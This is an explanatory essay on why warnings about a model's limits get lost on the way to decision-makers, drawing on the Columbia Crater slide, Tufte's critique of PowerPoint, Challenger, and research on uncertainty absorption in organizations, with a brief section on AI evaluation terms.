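# How warnings about a model's limits get lost on the way to decision-makers

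## Models, their limits and the warnings attached to them

In engineering and the sciences, a model is a simplified description of some part of the world, used to predict what that part will do. It may be one equation or a program that takes months to run. Every model leaves something out, so analysts attach caveats to their results, which are statements that limit what a reader may conclude from them. Some caveats matter a great deal. In January 2003, engineers estimated how badly a piece of foam had damaged the space shuttle Columbia, using a formula that nobody had tested on debris that large. The flight's managers never received a full account of this weakness, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth.

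### Calibration, domain of validity and extrapolation

Most models contain constants that theory alone does not supply. Calibration, which engineers also call tuning, means setting those constants so that the model reproduces measured results.

The statistician Tony O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, gives a deliberately simple example ("UQ" stands for uncertainty quantification). A machine turns effort into work. In an ideal machine the work would be a fixed multiple of the effort, so the model is a straight line through zero with a single constant, its slope. The real machine loses something to friction, and the loss grows as the effort goes up:

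work = 0.65 × effort / (1 + 0.05 × effort)

The analyst does not know this formula. She fits a straight line to 91 slightly noisy measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4 and gets a slope of 0.571. The figures below follow from O'Hagan's formula and that slope.

| Effort | Work the machine really does | Work the line predicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | −8% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.14 | −3% |
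| 4 | 2.17 | 2.28 | +5% |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.43 | +14% |
| 40 | 8.67 | 22.84 | +164% |

The line fits fairly well for efforts between 0.1 and 4, and O'Hagan remarks that it takes a lot of data to notice that the real curve bends. At an effort of 40, the prediction is more than two and a half times too high. The error grows at higher efforts because the line keeps climbing, while the real machine can never do more than 13 units of work.

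A model's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which somebody has checked it against reality and found that it holds up. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) uses the term "domain of validation" for nearly the same idea. The fitted line's domain of validity runs from 0.1 to 4, and even that is a little generous, because the analyst chose the slope to match the points in that range. Checking the line against new measurements would give better evidence.

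Extrapolation means using a model outside its domain of validity. An analyst can't detect it from the arithmetic, since multiplying 40 by 0.571 is as easy as multiplying 3 by 0.571 and the answer has as many decimal places. NASA therefore distinguishes the domain of validation from what it calls the model's limits, the wider range in which the model still produces results. A programmer can add a check that flags inputs beyond the limits, as NASA's (2026) handbook for applying the standard recommends. Without such a check, the analyst has to remember the range over which the model was tested.

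A model's limits are harder to see when it has several inputs, because a single input can put a case outside them. Boeing's engineers estimated the damage to Columbia with a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-shield tiles. The foam was within Crater's limits for speed and density, but its estimated diameter was three times the maximum.

Analysts extrapolate because they often face cases that nobody could test, so extrapolation is not in itself a mistake. Sometimes the answer is good enough. At an effort of 6, for example, the line is 14% off, which many buyers of a machine could accept. But outside the domain, the analyst no longer has evidence that the answer is good enough.

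### Four kinds of statement

Suppose the analyst now reports that the machine will do 22.8 units of work at an effort of 40. She or someone near her could attach any of these sentences to the figure.

| Kind of statement | How it might read | What would settle the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Domain warning | "The fit rests on tests at efforts up to 4. This prediction is for 40, and the true figure could be far lower." | A test at or near 40 |
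| Statement of input uncertainty | "The effort will be somewhere between 38 and 42, so the work will be between 21.7 and 24.0." | A better measurement of the effort |
| Dissenting opinion | "One member of the team expects the machine to jam and advises against buying it." | Hearing the argument and looking for evidence on it |
| Boilerplate disclaimer | "All predictions are estimates and actual results may vary." | Nothing |

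A domain warning is a caveat that a model's result rests on extrapolation. A full warning also covers how far outside its domain the model was used and how that might affect the result. NASA requires an analyst who goes outside the domain to "placard" the result with the type of limit exceeded, the extent, and an assessment of the consequences.

Input uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into the model. The sentence in the table describes only what happens if the effort turns out a bit higher or lower, assuming the straight line is correct. NASA has a separate requirement for reporting uncertainty, which analysts can meet with numbers, with words such as "small" or "large", or by stating that no estimate exists.

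A dissenting opinion is a particular person's disagreement with a result. It may contain a domain warning, as when an engineer objects because the tests stopped at 4, but a colleague can also dissent from a result well inside the tested range. An analyst can attach a domain warning to a result she believes and recommends. NASA requires reports to decision-makers to include the domain warning and the uncertainty estimate, but only recommends that they include dissenting technical opinions.

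A warning is boilerplate if it would fit another result equally well. "Actual results may vary" is as true of the prediction for an effort of 3 as of the prediction for 40, so it doesn't help a reader decide which one to distrust. A warning that the tests stopped at 4 applies only to the prediction for 40.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "uncertainty". NASA's standard lists several meanings for it. One is the amount by which a calculated value may differ from the true one. Another is an imperfect state of knowledge, with the "applicability of information" among its causes. So an analyst may say "there is considerable uncertainty here" and mean that the model should not be used for this case, while the manager takes it to mean that the answer is 22.8, plus or minus some error. The manager will then ask for a bigger margin or a better measurement of the effort, neither of which makes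 the model applicable.

### What an error bar leaves out

A domain warning can look like a vaguer version of an error bar, something a more diligent analyst would have turned into a number. That is mostly wrong, and the reason is easiest to see with a little notation from O'Hagan's slides. Call the model's output y and the true value in the world z. The true value is then the model's output plus whatever gap remains between them:

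z = y + (z − y)

To handle input uncertainty, the analyst runs the model on a range of plausible inputs instead of a single one and looks at the spread of y. The calculation uses only the model, so it leaves out the gap, z − y, which O'Hagan treats as a different kind of doubt and calls structural uncertainty. He complains that applied mathematicians working on uncertainty quantification have good tools for passing input uncertainty through a model but do not account for structural uncertainty.

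In the machine example, the statement about input uncertainty gave an output range of 21.7 to 24.0. Efforts between 38 and 42 would really produce between 8.5 and 8.8. The range was calculated honestly, but it was far too high because it allowed for uncertainty about the effort and not for the error in the model's line.

The analyst could also report how precisely her measurements pin down the slope. O'Hagan gives a standard deviation of 0.012 for the 0.571, which at an effort of 40 gives a prediction of 22.8 plus or minus about 0.5. The true value is nearly thirty of those standard deviations away. The standard deviation of the slope is 0.029 with 11 measurements and 0.012 with 91. With an unlimited number it would be zero, but the slope would be 0.565, and the prediction at 40 would still be far from the truth. As O'Hagan puts it, with more data "we become more sure of these wrong values".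 An analyst who tests very thoroughly inside the range therefore ends up with a very small error bar on an extrapolation, which a manager takes as a sign of quality.

Statisticians can include the gap between the model and the real machine in the calculation as an unknown function and estimate it along with the slope. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, who studied the same machine at length, found that leaving the gap out can give "biased and over-confident" estimates and that including it makes predictions correct within the range of the data. Including it helps much less beyond that range. The measurements contain no information about the gap at an effort of 40, so the calculation relies on the fitted line with a wide band of uncertainty around it, and O'Hagan warns that the band "may still not be wide enough".

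Knowledge from outside the measurements improved the results in the example: the gap is zero when the effort is zero, and it grows more negative as the effort rises, as expected from friction. So an analyst can sometimes put a number on a domain warning, but that number is only as good as the understanding of the physics behind it. A decision-maker who sees the number without the warning cannot know that it depends on this understanding.

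### Conservative models

Engineers call a model conservative when its errors fall on the safe side, which for a model that predicts damage means predicting too much. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of the shuttle, explains that the Crater formula was called conservative because, within certain limits, it had predicted worse damage than tests then showed. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage* quotes the Boeing engineers who ran the formula as telling NASA that it was "designed to be conservative".

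The evidence that Crater was conservative came from a pattern in test results and covered only the conditions tested. "Designed to be" makes conservatism sound like a property of the formula under any conditions. The Board states that Crater gives conservative predictions inside its validated limits but that its "precision is unknown" outside them, so errors there could be on the dangerous side.

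The straight line's errors can change from safe to unsafe as effort increases. For a buyer who needs the machine to do at least a certain amount of work, a prediction that is too low is safe. She checks the line at efforts of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and each time the machine does a little more work than predicted. She reasonably concludes that the line is conservative. But just below an effort of 3, the real curve crosses under the line, and from then on every prediction is too high. At an effort of 40, she gets 8.7 units of work when she was counting on at least 22.8. Her five checks could not have revealed this, because all five errors were on the safe side.

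A model can sometimes stay conservative outside the range where it was tested, but showing this takes a different sort of argument. If the buyer has the opposite worry, that the machine will do too much work and overload whatever it drives, she could use the ideal line, which has a slope of 0.65 and assumes no friction. Friction can only reduce the work done, so this line is too high at every effort, tested or untested, and it will err on the safe side as long as the claim about friction is true. When someone calls a model conservative, it is worth asking whether they mean that it has erred safely so far, or that they know of an effect the model ignores and the direction of that effect.

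### Terms for AI evaluations

The same problem arises with tests of artificial intelligence, which come with a vocabulary of their own.

An **AI evaluation** is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluators usually give the model a set of tasks, score the results, and treat the scores as evidence about how the model will behave once people use it.

The **evaluator** is whoever runs the test, either the company that built the model or an outside body such as a government institute or research group. Like the analyst in an engineering organization, the evaluator knows the most about the test but often has little say in the decision.

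A **system card** is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety and capability tests. It can include the developer's summary of results from outside evaluators.

A **capability threshold** is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. A typical example is the ability to give real help with making a biological weapon. The developer judges whether a model has reached the threshold, based in large part on evaluation results.

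A test's harness is the software around the model while the test runs, such as its tools, memory and prompts. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out the model's best performance.

An evaluation score is measured under particular conditions, and the people who act on it will use the model under different ones. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, note that benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) measure a system's outputs in certain contexts and may not predict its behaviour in others. Developers nonetheless use them as criteria for deployment. Weidinger and colleagues also cite a count showing that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. An evaluator who writes "this score holds for this harness and this amount of elicitation" is therefore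 giving a domain warning, like the analyst who wrote that her tests stopped at 4.

Conservatism also applies to tests of dangerous capability, where the safe error is to overstate what the model can do. Weak elicitation leads to understating it, because a model that fails the test may succeed when somebody tries harder.

After the loss of Columbia, NASA set out to write rules for handling models. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, explains that the standard deliberately focused on what analysts report to decision-makers rather than on the methods of each discipline. The overall goal was to ensure that the credibility of a result was "properly conveyed" to the people making critical decisions. A figure like 22.8 passes easily from analyst to manager to decision-maker because it is short and looks complete, but the statements attached to it may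 not all travel with it.

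## The explanation from briefing slides

Columbia's managers never heard that the foam was far outside Crater's tested range, and a slide gets much of the blame. On 24 January 2003 the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers studying the foam strike, briefed the Mission Evaluation Room, the flight's engineering support office, with slides that Boeing had prepared. Edward Tufte, a Yale professor emeritus known for his books on data display, saw the slides on a NASA website after the accident and wrote an analysis of one in March 2003. He argued that its layout and wording hid Crater's weakness, and that slide software encourages people to write this way.

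### The Boeing slide, line by line

Counting the title, the slide has eleven lines on six levels: title, large bullet, dash, diamond, small bullet and parentheses. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted it with Tufte's notes. On the slide, "SOFI" stands for spray-on foam insulation, and "ramp" means the part of the fuel tank's foam that broke off.

| Line | Level | Content |
|---|---|---|
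| 1 | Title | "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" |
| 2 | Large bullet | Boeing reviewed the foam-on-tile tests behind Crater, along with data from Southwest Research |
| 3 | Dash | "Crater overpredicted penetration of tile coating significantly" |
| 4 | Diamond | Whether foam gets through the coating depends on its speed at right angles to the tile |
| 5 | Small bullet | That speed varies with the size of the piece (200 feet per second for 3 cubic inches, for example) |
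| 6 | Diamond | Soft foam needs "significant energy" to get through the hard coating |
| 7 | Small bullet | "Test results do show that it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" |
| 8 | Diamond | Once through, foam "can cause significant damage" |
| 9 | Small bullet | Above that point, minor variations in energy "can cause significant tile damage" |
| 10 | Dash | "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database" |
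| 11 | Diamond | "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test" |

Tufte points out that "conservatism" in the slide's title described the choice of models, not the damage that Boeing expected, though the title reads like good news about the tiles. Line 3 supports the title with Crater's record of overpredicting in tests, but lines 10 and 11 show that Columbia's foam was far outside the range of those tests. A careful reader who reached the end would have to reject the title. Tufte proposed replacing it with "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

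The most alarming physics is in the middle of the slide. According to lines 6 to 9, the coating resists soft foam until a piece is heavy and fast enough, and beyond that point a little more energy causes much more damage. Line 11 concerns a piece hundreds of times bigger than the ones in the tests. The engineers did not connect these two facts anywhere on the slide.

"Significant" or "significantly" appears five times, never in the statistical sense. Tufte reads it in line 3 as meaning roughly "detectable in a calibration exercise that hardly applies here". In the lines about damage it can mean enough damage to kill the crew, and in line 10 it means a 640-fold difference. Line 7 is the only place where the engineers admit that foam can break the tiles, but the line refers to the damage as "it", so the reader has to work out what is possible.

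The figure 640 does not appear on the slide. The reader has to divide 1,920 by 3 to get it, and the slide spells the unit three different ways. (Later analysis put the ratio at 400.) The slide does include the domain warning. The engineers stated which limit they had exceeded and by how much, but not how this might affect the answer, which the rule NASA later adopted for such results also requires.

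The Board's printed copy is dated 2/21/03, nearly three weeks after the accident, and the Board does not explain the date on that page. Tufte (2005), in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science*, a discussion on his website, says the slides were made during two or three days of the flight.

### From one slide to all slides

Tufte's complaint extends to slides in general. In *PowerPoint Is Evil*, a magazine article, he estimates that a business slide typically shows 40 words, or about eight seconds of reading. Presenters therefore need many slides, and the audience sees them one after another when it should be comparing them side by side. Tufte (2003) also reports in *New edition of "The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint"* that pages in slide format carry 2% to 10% as much text as a page of a non-fiction bestseller.

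This part of the case doesn't fit the Boeing slide well. The slide holds about 120 words, three times the number Tufte gives as typical, and a plain statement that the tests did not cover this foam would have taken fewer than a dozen of them. Lack of space may explain clipped phrases such as "Tile Penetration", but not why the reassuring finding went into the title and the disqualifying one to the bottom.

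The Board endorsed Tufte's reading and found it easy to understand how a senior manager could read the slide without realizing that lives were at stake. NASA officials also kept giving the Board's investigators similar slides in place of technical reports, and the Board said this "endemic use" of slides illustrated NASA's problems with technical communication.

Two years later, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) made a second complaint in an annex to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*. People often credit it to the whole Task Group, the outside panel that checked how NASA had carried out the Board's recommendations. The annex described decisions whose reasons were recorded only in slides or e-mails. Engineers sometimes defined a requirement in a presentation, got it approved with a cover letter and never moved it into a formal document. When the Task Group asked for data,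 it often received a presentation with no supporting documentation. Many young engineers, they wrote, did not seem to know how to prepare a formal report or why anyone would need one.

Tufte later wrote that "both review boards" had found slides unfit for engineering reports, which overstates the second board's position. *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005) reported that the annex came from seven of the panel's 26 members. The two co-chairs said that it did not represent the panel's views and was in the report at the request of NASA's administrator. But the seven were not alone. NASA's Engineering and Safety Center had reviewed four projects in 2004, and its director, Ralph Roe, named curbing "PowerPoint engineering" as the biggest lesson.

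Their complaint also differs from Tufte's, which is about readers who misunderstand a slide. They are worried about a reader who understands the slide, has doubts, and finds no report to check. The seven did not object to slides as talking points, and Roe did not object either if there was a report to support them.

### Who saw the slide

Harris (2004), in *Missing the Point*, an article on slides in government, calls the Boeing slide "pivotal" in the failure of NASA's executives to grasp the danger. But the managers on the Mission Management Team who decided what to do about the foam did not attend the 7:00 briefing where the engineers showed the slide. They heard an informal spoken summary from the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room. The Board reports that the engineers' briefing took 40 minutes and that the deciding managers spent three minutes on the subject. The slides were also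 e-mailed, according to Tufte's notes, which do not list the recipients. So the slide could have influenced the people at the briefing and whoever opened the attachment.

The best evidence for Tufte's explanation concerns one person at the briefing, the Mission Evaluation Room manager. In *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, another discussion on his website, Tufte (2003) quotes a passage of the Board's report which says that the Debris Assessment Team presented its Crater analysis as incomplete and uncertain, but the manager took it to be rigorous and quantitative. The Board connects this with the headings, the arrangement and the size of the bullets on the key chart. If the manager misunderstood the analysis, the Mission Management Team was going to misunderstand it too.

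The same passage limits how much the slide can explain. The Board writes that the chart highlighted "what management already believed", so the belief came before the chart. The manager had also listened to the engineers for most of an hour. In the Board's account, the uncertainties were lost when the manager condensed the briefing into a spoken summary, which involved no slide. A better title might have changed that summary, but it would still have had only three minutes to influence a meeting whose leader, on the tapes, was hurrying towards the conclusion that there was no safety problem.

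Bad layout also cannot explain why the engineers did not include a slide on the need for better imagery. Managers had already refused their request for pictures of the wing, and the Board calls the team demoralized.

The slide probably did some harm, mostly through one influential listener, but there isn't enough evidence to say that it misled the people in charge.

### The software, the bullet list and the writing

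Tufte holds that PowerPoint is "inherently defective" and that blaming the user means blaming the victim. After examining thousands of slides from many fields, he argued that either the software was at fault or nearly all its users were stupid, and he did not believe the users were stupid.

A third possibility is that slides differ from reports partly because of the circumstances in which people write them. People use slides when they are in a hurry, when the meeting is short or when their boss expects slides, while the same person writing a journal article has months and a referee. Comparing typical slides with typical reports therefore doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the occasion. The Boeing slides were made in a few days during a crisis.

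The history of the bullet list also counts against blaming the software. Tufte quotes the physicist Richard Feynman complaining about the bullets in NASA's briefing books and slides during the 1986 inquiry into the loss of the shuttle Challenger. PowerPoint first went on sale in 1987, so NASA's engineers were evidently writing this way without it. Feynman's complaint still suggests that bullet lists may be a problem, whatever program produces them.

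Several of Tufte's critics blame the writing. Karl Keller, a communications consultant, replied to Tufte that a vague "it" would be just as vague in a nicely typeset document. So would the inference that things were fine because tests on 3-cubic-inch pieces had gone well. David Glover, an advertising writer, rewrote the slide as three bullets: the tests used small pieces of foam, the piece that struck Columbia was 10 to 20 times larger, and "We don't know how much damage this could cause." He added a slide recommending a spy satellite or space walk to find out.

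Glover's version is much better than Boeing's and is still a bulleted slide, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such slides are inherently defective. But he gives a ratio of 10 to 20, which no reading of the figures supports. By the volumes on the original slide, the foam was 640 times larger, and even by length it would be about nine times larger. Glover is a careful reader with a professional interest in clarity, and he still did not get the right number from "1920cu in vs 3 cu in".

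Harris found a similar defence in government. Annetta Cheek, who coordinated plain language at the Federal Aviation Administration, told Harris that people who read their slides aloud would read note cards aloud if they had them.

It is also unclear whether reports would have done better. A reader named Will Judge told Tufte that professionals who open a word processor tend to produce long, repetitive documents whose conclusions are hard to find, or "so caveated as to be absent". Tufte's answer was to ask for short reports in full sentences, like those in *Nature* and *Science*. Two scientists then objected that articles in these journals are so brief that authors leave out how they did their experiments, and one of them, Alex Merz, wrote that even an expert often can't assess the claims. If so, short reports can lose domain warnings too, since these are the kind of detail about method that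 writers cut to meet a tight page limit.

In 2006, Tufte criticized a NASA presentation on the fuel tank's foam. He found the main slides short of numbers and units, with an "infomercial tone". The back-up slides, kept in reserve for questions, were more quantitative and "at a higher intellectual level". The same organization made both sets in the same software, so the difference presumably lay in what the presenters thought each set was for. Tufte himself asked in the critique whether the software was weakening the evidence or whether there were "deeper intellectual failures", and left the question open.

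Another criticism is that slides are beside the point. Design Observer (2003), a design website, published an attack on Tufte arguing that people at NASA and Boeing did think the foam was dangerous, and that NASA's culture led others to ignore them. The slide could still have done harm, but on this account some people understood the danger and their understanding did not help.

### Putting the bottom line first

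After Columbia, NASA rehearsed its briefings in simulated crises, then used the new process on Discovery's flight in July and August 2005. One engineer's advice from that experience seems to contradict Tufte. *Trial and Error*, a list of lessons from the process in Government Executive, a magazine for US federal managers, quotes Justin Kerr, who led the team predicting where loose debris would go. He says to "put your bottom line at the top" and that "sometimes less information is more." He would recommend an action, summarize the reasons and give details if the managers ask.

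Kerr had led the foam impact tests that pinned down the cause of the Columbia accident, so he had reason to know what was at stake. Government Executive's *Getting to Liftoff* (2006) describes how he handled a warning of his own. A thermal blanket near Discovery's windshield had torn, and on day 6 Kerr asked where it would go if it came off. The managers were busy with something else and paid little attention. Two days later he told them that the blanket probably wouldn't come off, but that if it did when the shuttle was flying at Mach 6 or slower, it could badly damage the tail and one of the manoeuvring engines. "You have posed a mortal threat to the vehicle," said Wayne Hale, who ran the meeting. Hale ordered engineers to investigate at once. In about two days they tested damaged copies of the blanket in a wind tunnel, and the copies held together.

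Kerr's advice works when the bottom line includes the warning. Boeing's slide did put a bottom line at the top, but it was "conservatism". An engineer who follows Kerr's rule and picks the wrong line will lose the warning faster than one who writes a rambling report, because managers hear the details only if they ask, and the managers in the Columbia meeting did not. For a result that rests on extrapolation, the top line would need to be something like "nobody has tested this formula on debris of this size, and we need pictures of the wing".

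On the same flight, a domain warning did get through. Two strips of filler were sticking out between Discovery's heat-shield tiles and might have made the air turbulent too early during re-entry, overheating the shuttle. Chuck Campbell, an aerodynamicist, told the managers that anything beyond Mach 18 "is extrapolation" or theory without real data. According to Government Executive, it took three days of computation and a lot of explaining before they understood. They then sent an astronaut out to remove the strips. Time and explanation seem to have gotten the warning across, though the managers were also unusually willing to listen, two and a half years after losing a crew.

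### Evidence that would separate the format from the writing

Mark Reilly, another of Tufte's readers, asked whether anyone had independently compared what audiences learn from slides and from other methods. Tufte replied that the Board's experience was "a fairly clean test". It wasn't, because nobody had given a matched group of officials a written report of the same analysis.

Researchers could test whether the slide format itself hides warnings by preparing the Boeing analysis as both a slide and a short report, with two versions of each. One version would open with "conservatism" and mention the 640-fold gap at the end, and the other would open with the gap. They would randomly assign engineers and managers to the four documents, give everyone the same reading time, and ask them whether anybody had tested the formula on debris of this size and whether they wanted pictures of the wing.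 If readers of the slide that opened with the gap did as well as readers of the matching report, the problem would be the writing. If they missed the gap more often, the slide format would be part of the problem too.

The Columbia warning also had to be retold. So each reader should then give a three-minute spoken summary to someone who has seen neither document, and the researchers should question that person too. A report may well inform its first reader better than a slide does but lose that advantage once the reader summarizes it for someone else.

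None of this would test Roe's argument for reports, which is about how writing them affects the writer. He told Harris that writing things out in long form adds rigour and leads to a better product. To check that, researchers would have to give engineers the raw test data, ask half for slides and half for a report, and count how many in each group notice the gap and put it first. Both groups would need to have the two or three days that Boeing's engineers had, because a benefit that takes weeks of writing to appear would have come too late for Columbia.

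## The explanation from layers of management

Another explanation is that caveats get lost when results are retold, as they must be in a large organization because decision-makers can't read everything written below them. A result goes from an analyst to a supervisor, then to a manager, then to the manager's boss, and each of them passes on the conclusion with a little less of what lay behind it. On this view, a caveat can disappear whatever the report's format, even if the report is well written and everyone involved is honest and wants the right decision.

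The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that information generally gets "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy, meaning that people shorten and simplify it, and that weak signals of danger sometimes drop out. Repetition makes this worse, because managers who hear a conclusion often enough can stop seeing a problem as one.

The Board's example is an earlier foam strike in October 2002, when foam from the same part of the fuel tank hit a booster rocket on flight STS-112. At the readiness review for the next flight, officials justified launching by restating earlier assessments of foam loss. At the review for Columbia's flight, nobody discussed the strike. The head of the Mission Management Team asked for the reasoning behind the earlier decision only after NASA had launched two more shuttles and foam had hit Columbia. In an e-mail, she called that reasoning "lousy".

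### Uncertainty absorption

The American organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon described this mechanism in *Organizations* (1958) and called it uncertainty absorption. It happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. For example, the analyst who tested the machine at efforts up to 4 has 91 measurements, but she tells her supervisor only that the machine will do 22.8 units of work at an effort of 40. The supervisor then tells the purchasing manager that the machine is powerful enough. The manager can judge whether to trust the supervisor, but he has no evidence to check the claim against.

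March and Simon considered this necessary, since an organization would stop working if its head had to examine every measurement. The person lower down who examines them instead gains influence, because everyone above treats the conclusion as a fact and builds on it. Sending all the evidence to the top would not help much. The people there would have to absorb the uncertainty themselves, with less time and usually less expertise.

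Caveats are especially likely to get lost because they describe how a conclusion relates to its evidence. "The tests stopped at 4" means little to a manager who has only heard that the machine is powerful enough and doesn't know that the claim came from tests. A supervisor who drops the sentence may believe she is sparing him a technical detail. The warning is more likely to get through if the analyst herself states it as a conclusion, such as "we don't know whether this machine is powerful enough."

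### Structural secrecy and the Challenger launch

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a similar view from a different accident. The shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch if the seals were colder than 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. The forecast was far colder, so part of the engineers' case was a domain warning. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who were responsible for the boosters, challenged the evidence in a teleconference, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

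The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know the recent history of problems with the O-rings. They did not know that Thiokol had first advised in writing against a launch below 53°F, or that its engineers still objected after their managers had given way. The Commission also found that Marshall had formally listed the O-ring problem as a reason not to launch and then waived it flight after flight, and that no rule required higher levels of management to consider the waivers.

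The Commission suspected Marshall's managers of keeping problems to themselves. Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that the managers believed they were following procedure. The boosters were their responsibility, no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joint, and they had settled their disagreement with the contractor, so they thought the procedures did not require them to report it.

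Vaughan calls the general pattern structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's structure unintentionally keeps people from knowing what others know. Specialists divide up the work, so people outside a specialty can't easily judge what they hear about it. Rules define what counts as reportable, and each level reviews mainly what the level below has marked as new or unresolved, so someone can follow every rule and still leave the people above uninformed.

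Her account fits the unreported teleconference better than it fits the history of the seals. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the O-rings, and the Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. The information passed through the layers of management, but headquarters did not act on it. The explanation from unwelcome news covers whether Marshall's managers deliberately withheld anything.

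Something close to structural secrecy recurred during Columbia's flight. Engineers at NASA's Johnson and Langley centres exchanged e-mails about their worries over the foam strike and what they wanted to do about it, but the messages never reached the Mission Management Team. The Board writes that the engineers "were separated from the decision-making process by distance and rank". It also says the most compelling single reason for the poor communication was that the Debris Assessment Team lacked a connection to the two levels above it.

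### Who is most certain about a model

If each layer strips out doubt, confidence should rise with distance from the analysis. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a more complicated pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. He distinguished three groups by how certain they were about the missiles' accuracy:

- The people who produced the knowledge, such as guidance engineers, knew how much judgement had gone into the figures and had real doubts.
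- The people who relied on the missiles and were committed to the programme, without having worked on the measurements, had the fewest doubts.
- People who were alienated from the programme or committed to a rival, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, had the most.

MacKenzie drew a curve of uncertainty against distance from the work and named the dip in its middle the certainty trough. The curve is a schematic summary of what he heard in interviews, not a plot of measurements. It describes the Mission Evaluation Room manager rather well. The manager relied on Crater's output without having produced it, and he considered the analysis rigorous although its producers had presented it as incomplete.

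In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who did fieldwork among climate modellers in the United States, objected to the left-hand side of the curve. She found that the people who built climate models were not reliably the most alert to their weaknesses. They had invested years in the models, and after long days with the simulations they could slip into talking as if the output were observations of the real climate. Some also felt they had to defend the models in front of outsiders. Atmospheric scientists who worked with measurements and did not build models were sometimes better placed to see the flaws. It is also not always clear who the producer is, since a climate model has many builders and each knows only some of its parts.

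Lahsen's objection applies to the explanation from layers of management, which depends on analysts giving a full warning in the first place. If the analysts no longer recognize the model's limits, their warning is weak or missing from the start, and it would not help for managers to pass on exactly what they were told.

Something similar had happened with Crater. The Board reports that a Boeing team in Huntington Beach, California, handled the Crater analyses until shortly before Columbia's last flight. Boeing then moved the work to its Houston office, and few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate. In October 2002 the shuttle program predicted in a risk assessment that the move would increase the risk to missions until the end of 2003. NASA and its main shuttle contractor drew up a transition plan but did not fully carry it out, and the replacements received uneven training.

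Boeing had moved the Crater formula to Houston without the Huntington Beach engineers who knew its limits, and Columbia's flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without their guidance. Neither the Houston engineers nor the program's managers asked the old team for help, although the foam was hundreds of times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. The Board thinks the experienced engineers might have cautioned against using the formula at all. The Houston engineers were among MacKenzie's producers because they ran the model, but they knew it about as well as a user would.

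### The arithmetic of handoffs

Economists have quantified the loss at each layer. Gordon Tullock's *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) and Anthony Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) showed how modest distortions by individual officials add up across many levels of a hierarchy. Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) applied the idea to firms. In his model, only a fraction of what a boss intends survives each level, so the losses compound and limit how large a firm can usefully become. None of these works is about caveats in particular, and Tullock and Downs attributed much of the distortion to self-interest, but losses compound the same way when they are unintentional.

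Suppose each person who passes a result on has an 80% chance of keeping the caveat. The chance that it survives four handoffs is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so it is lost more often than not even though each person usually keeps it.

If a second chain of four people reports the same result to the same decision-maker, and the two chains lose the caveat independently, both lose it with probability 0.59 × 0.59, or 35%, so it gets through at least one chain 65% of the time. The improvement shrinks quickly if the chains share people. If both run through the same first three people and separate only for the last handoff, the caveat gets through with probability 0.8³ × (1 − 0.2²), or 49%.

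| Arrangement | Chance that the caveat arrives |
|---|---|
| One chain, four handoffs at 0.8 | 41% |
| One chain, three handoffs at 0.8 | 51% |
| One chain, four handoffs at 0.9 | 66% |
| Two independent chains of four at 0.8 | 65% |
| Two chains that share the first handoff | 61% |
| Two chains that share the first three handoffs | 49% |

Raising each person's care from 0.8 to 0.9 helps as much as adding a second chain. Removing one layer helps slightly more than adding a second chain that splits from the first only at the end.

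Downs discussed similar remedies, and thought superiors could use several overlapping sources, bypass intermediate levels, or correct for the known biases of the people reporting to them. The Board noted that the US Navy's nuclear reactor program requires "redundant paths" for communicating problems. NASA had several paths on paper, but in practice one official, the chief of the Space Shuttle safety division at Johnson, represented his centre, the shuttle program and the safety office at headquarters. The Board called his position a "single point of failure". In the table's terms, these paths shared a handoff. The Board also cautioned against blind faith in redundant warnings, since every extra system adds complexity.

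The figures assume that every handoff has the same chance of success, that losses are independent, and that nobody restores a lost caveat. In the Columbia case, there were only two handoffs between the analysts and the managers who made the decision. If each had an 80% chance of success, the warning would have gotten through 64% of the time. The number of layers therefore explains little in that case, and the question is why the handoff that cut a 40-minute briefing to three minutes went so badly.

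### Relays of people

Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied how information changes as people pass it along. Frederic Bartlett had people retell a story or redraw a picture from the previous person's version, and his book *Remembering* (1932) made the method well known. Williamson cited this work, including a drawing of an owl that ended up as a cat. Participants in more recent experiments, like Bartlett's, had nothing to gain from leaving anything out, so these experiments test whether information gets lost even when no one has a motive to drop it.

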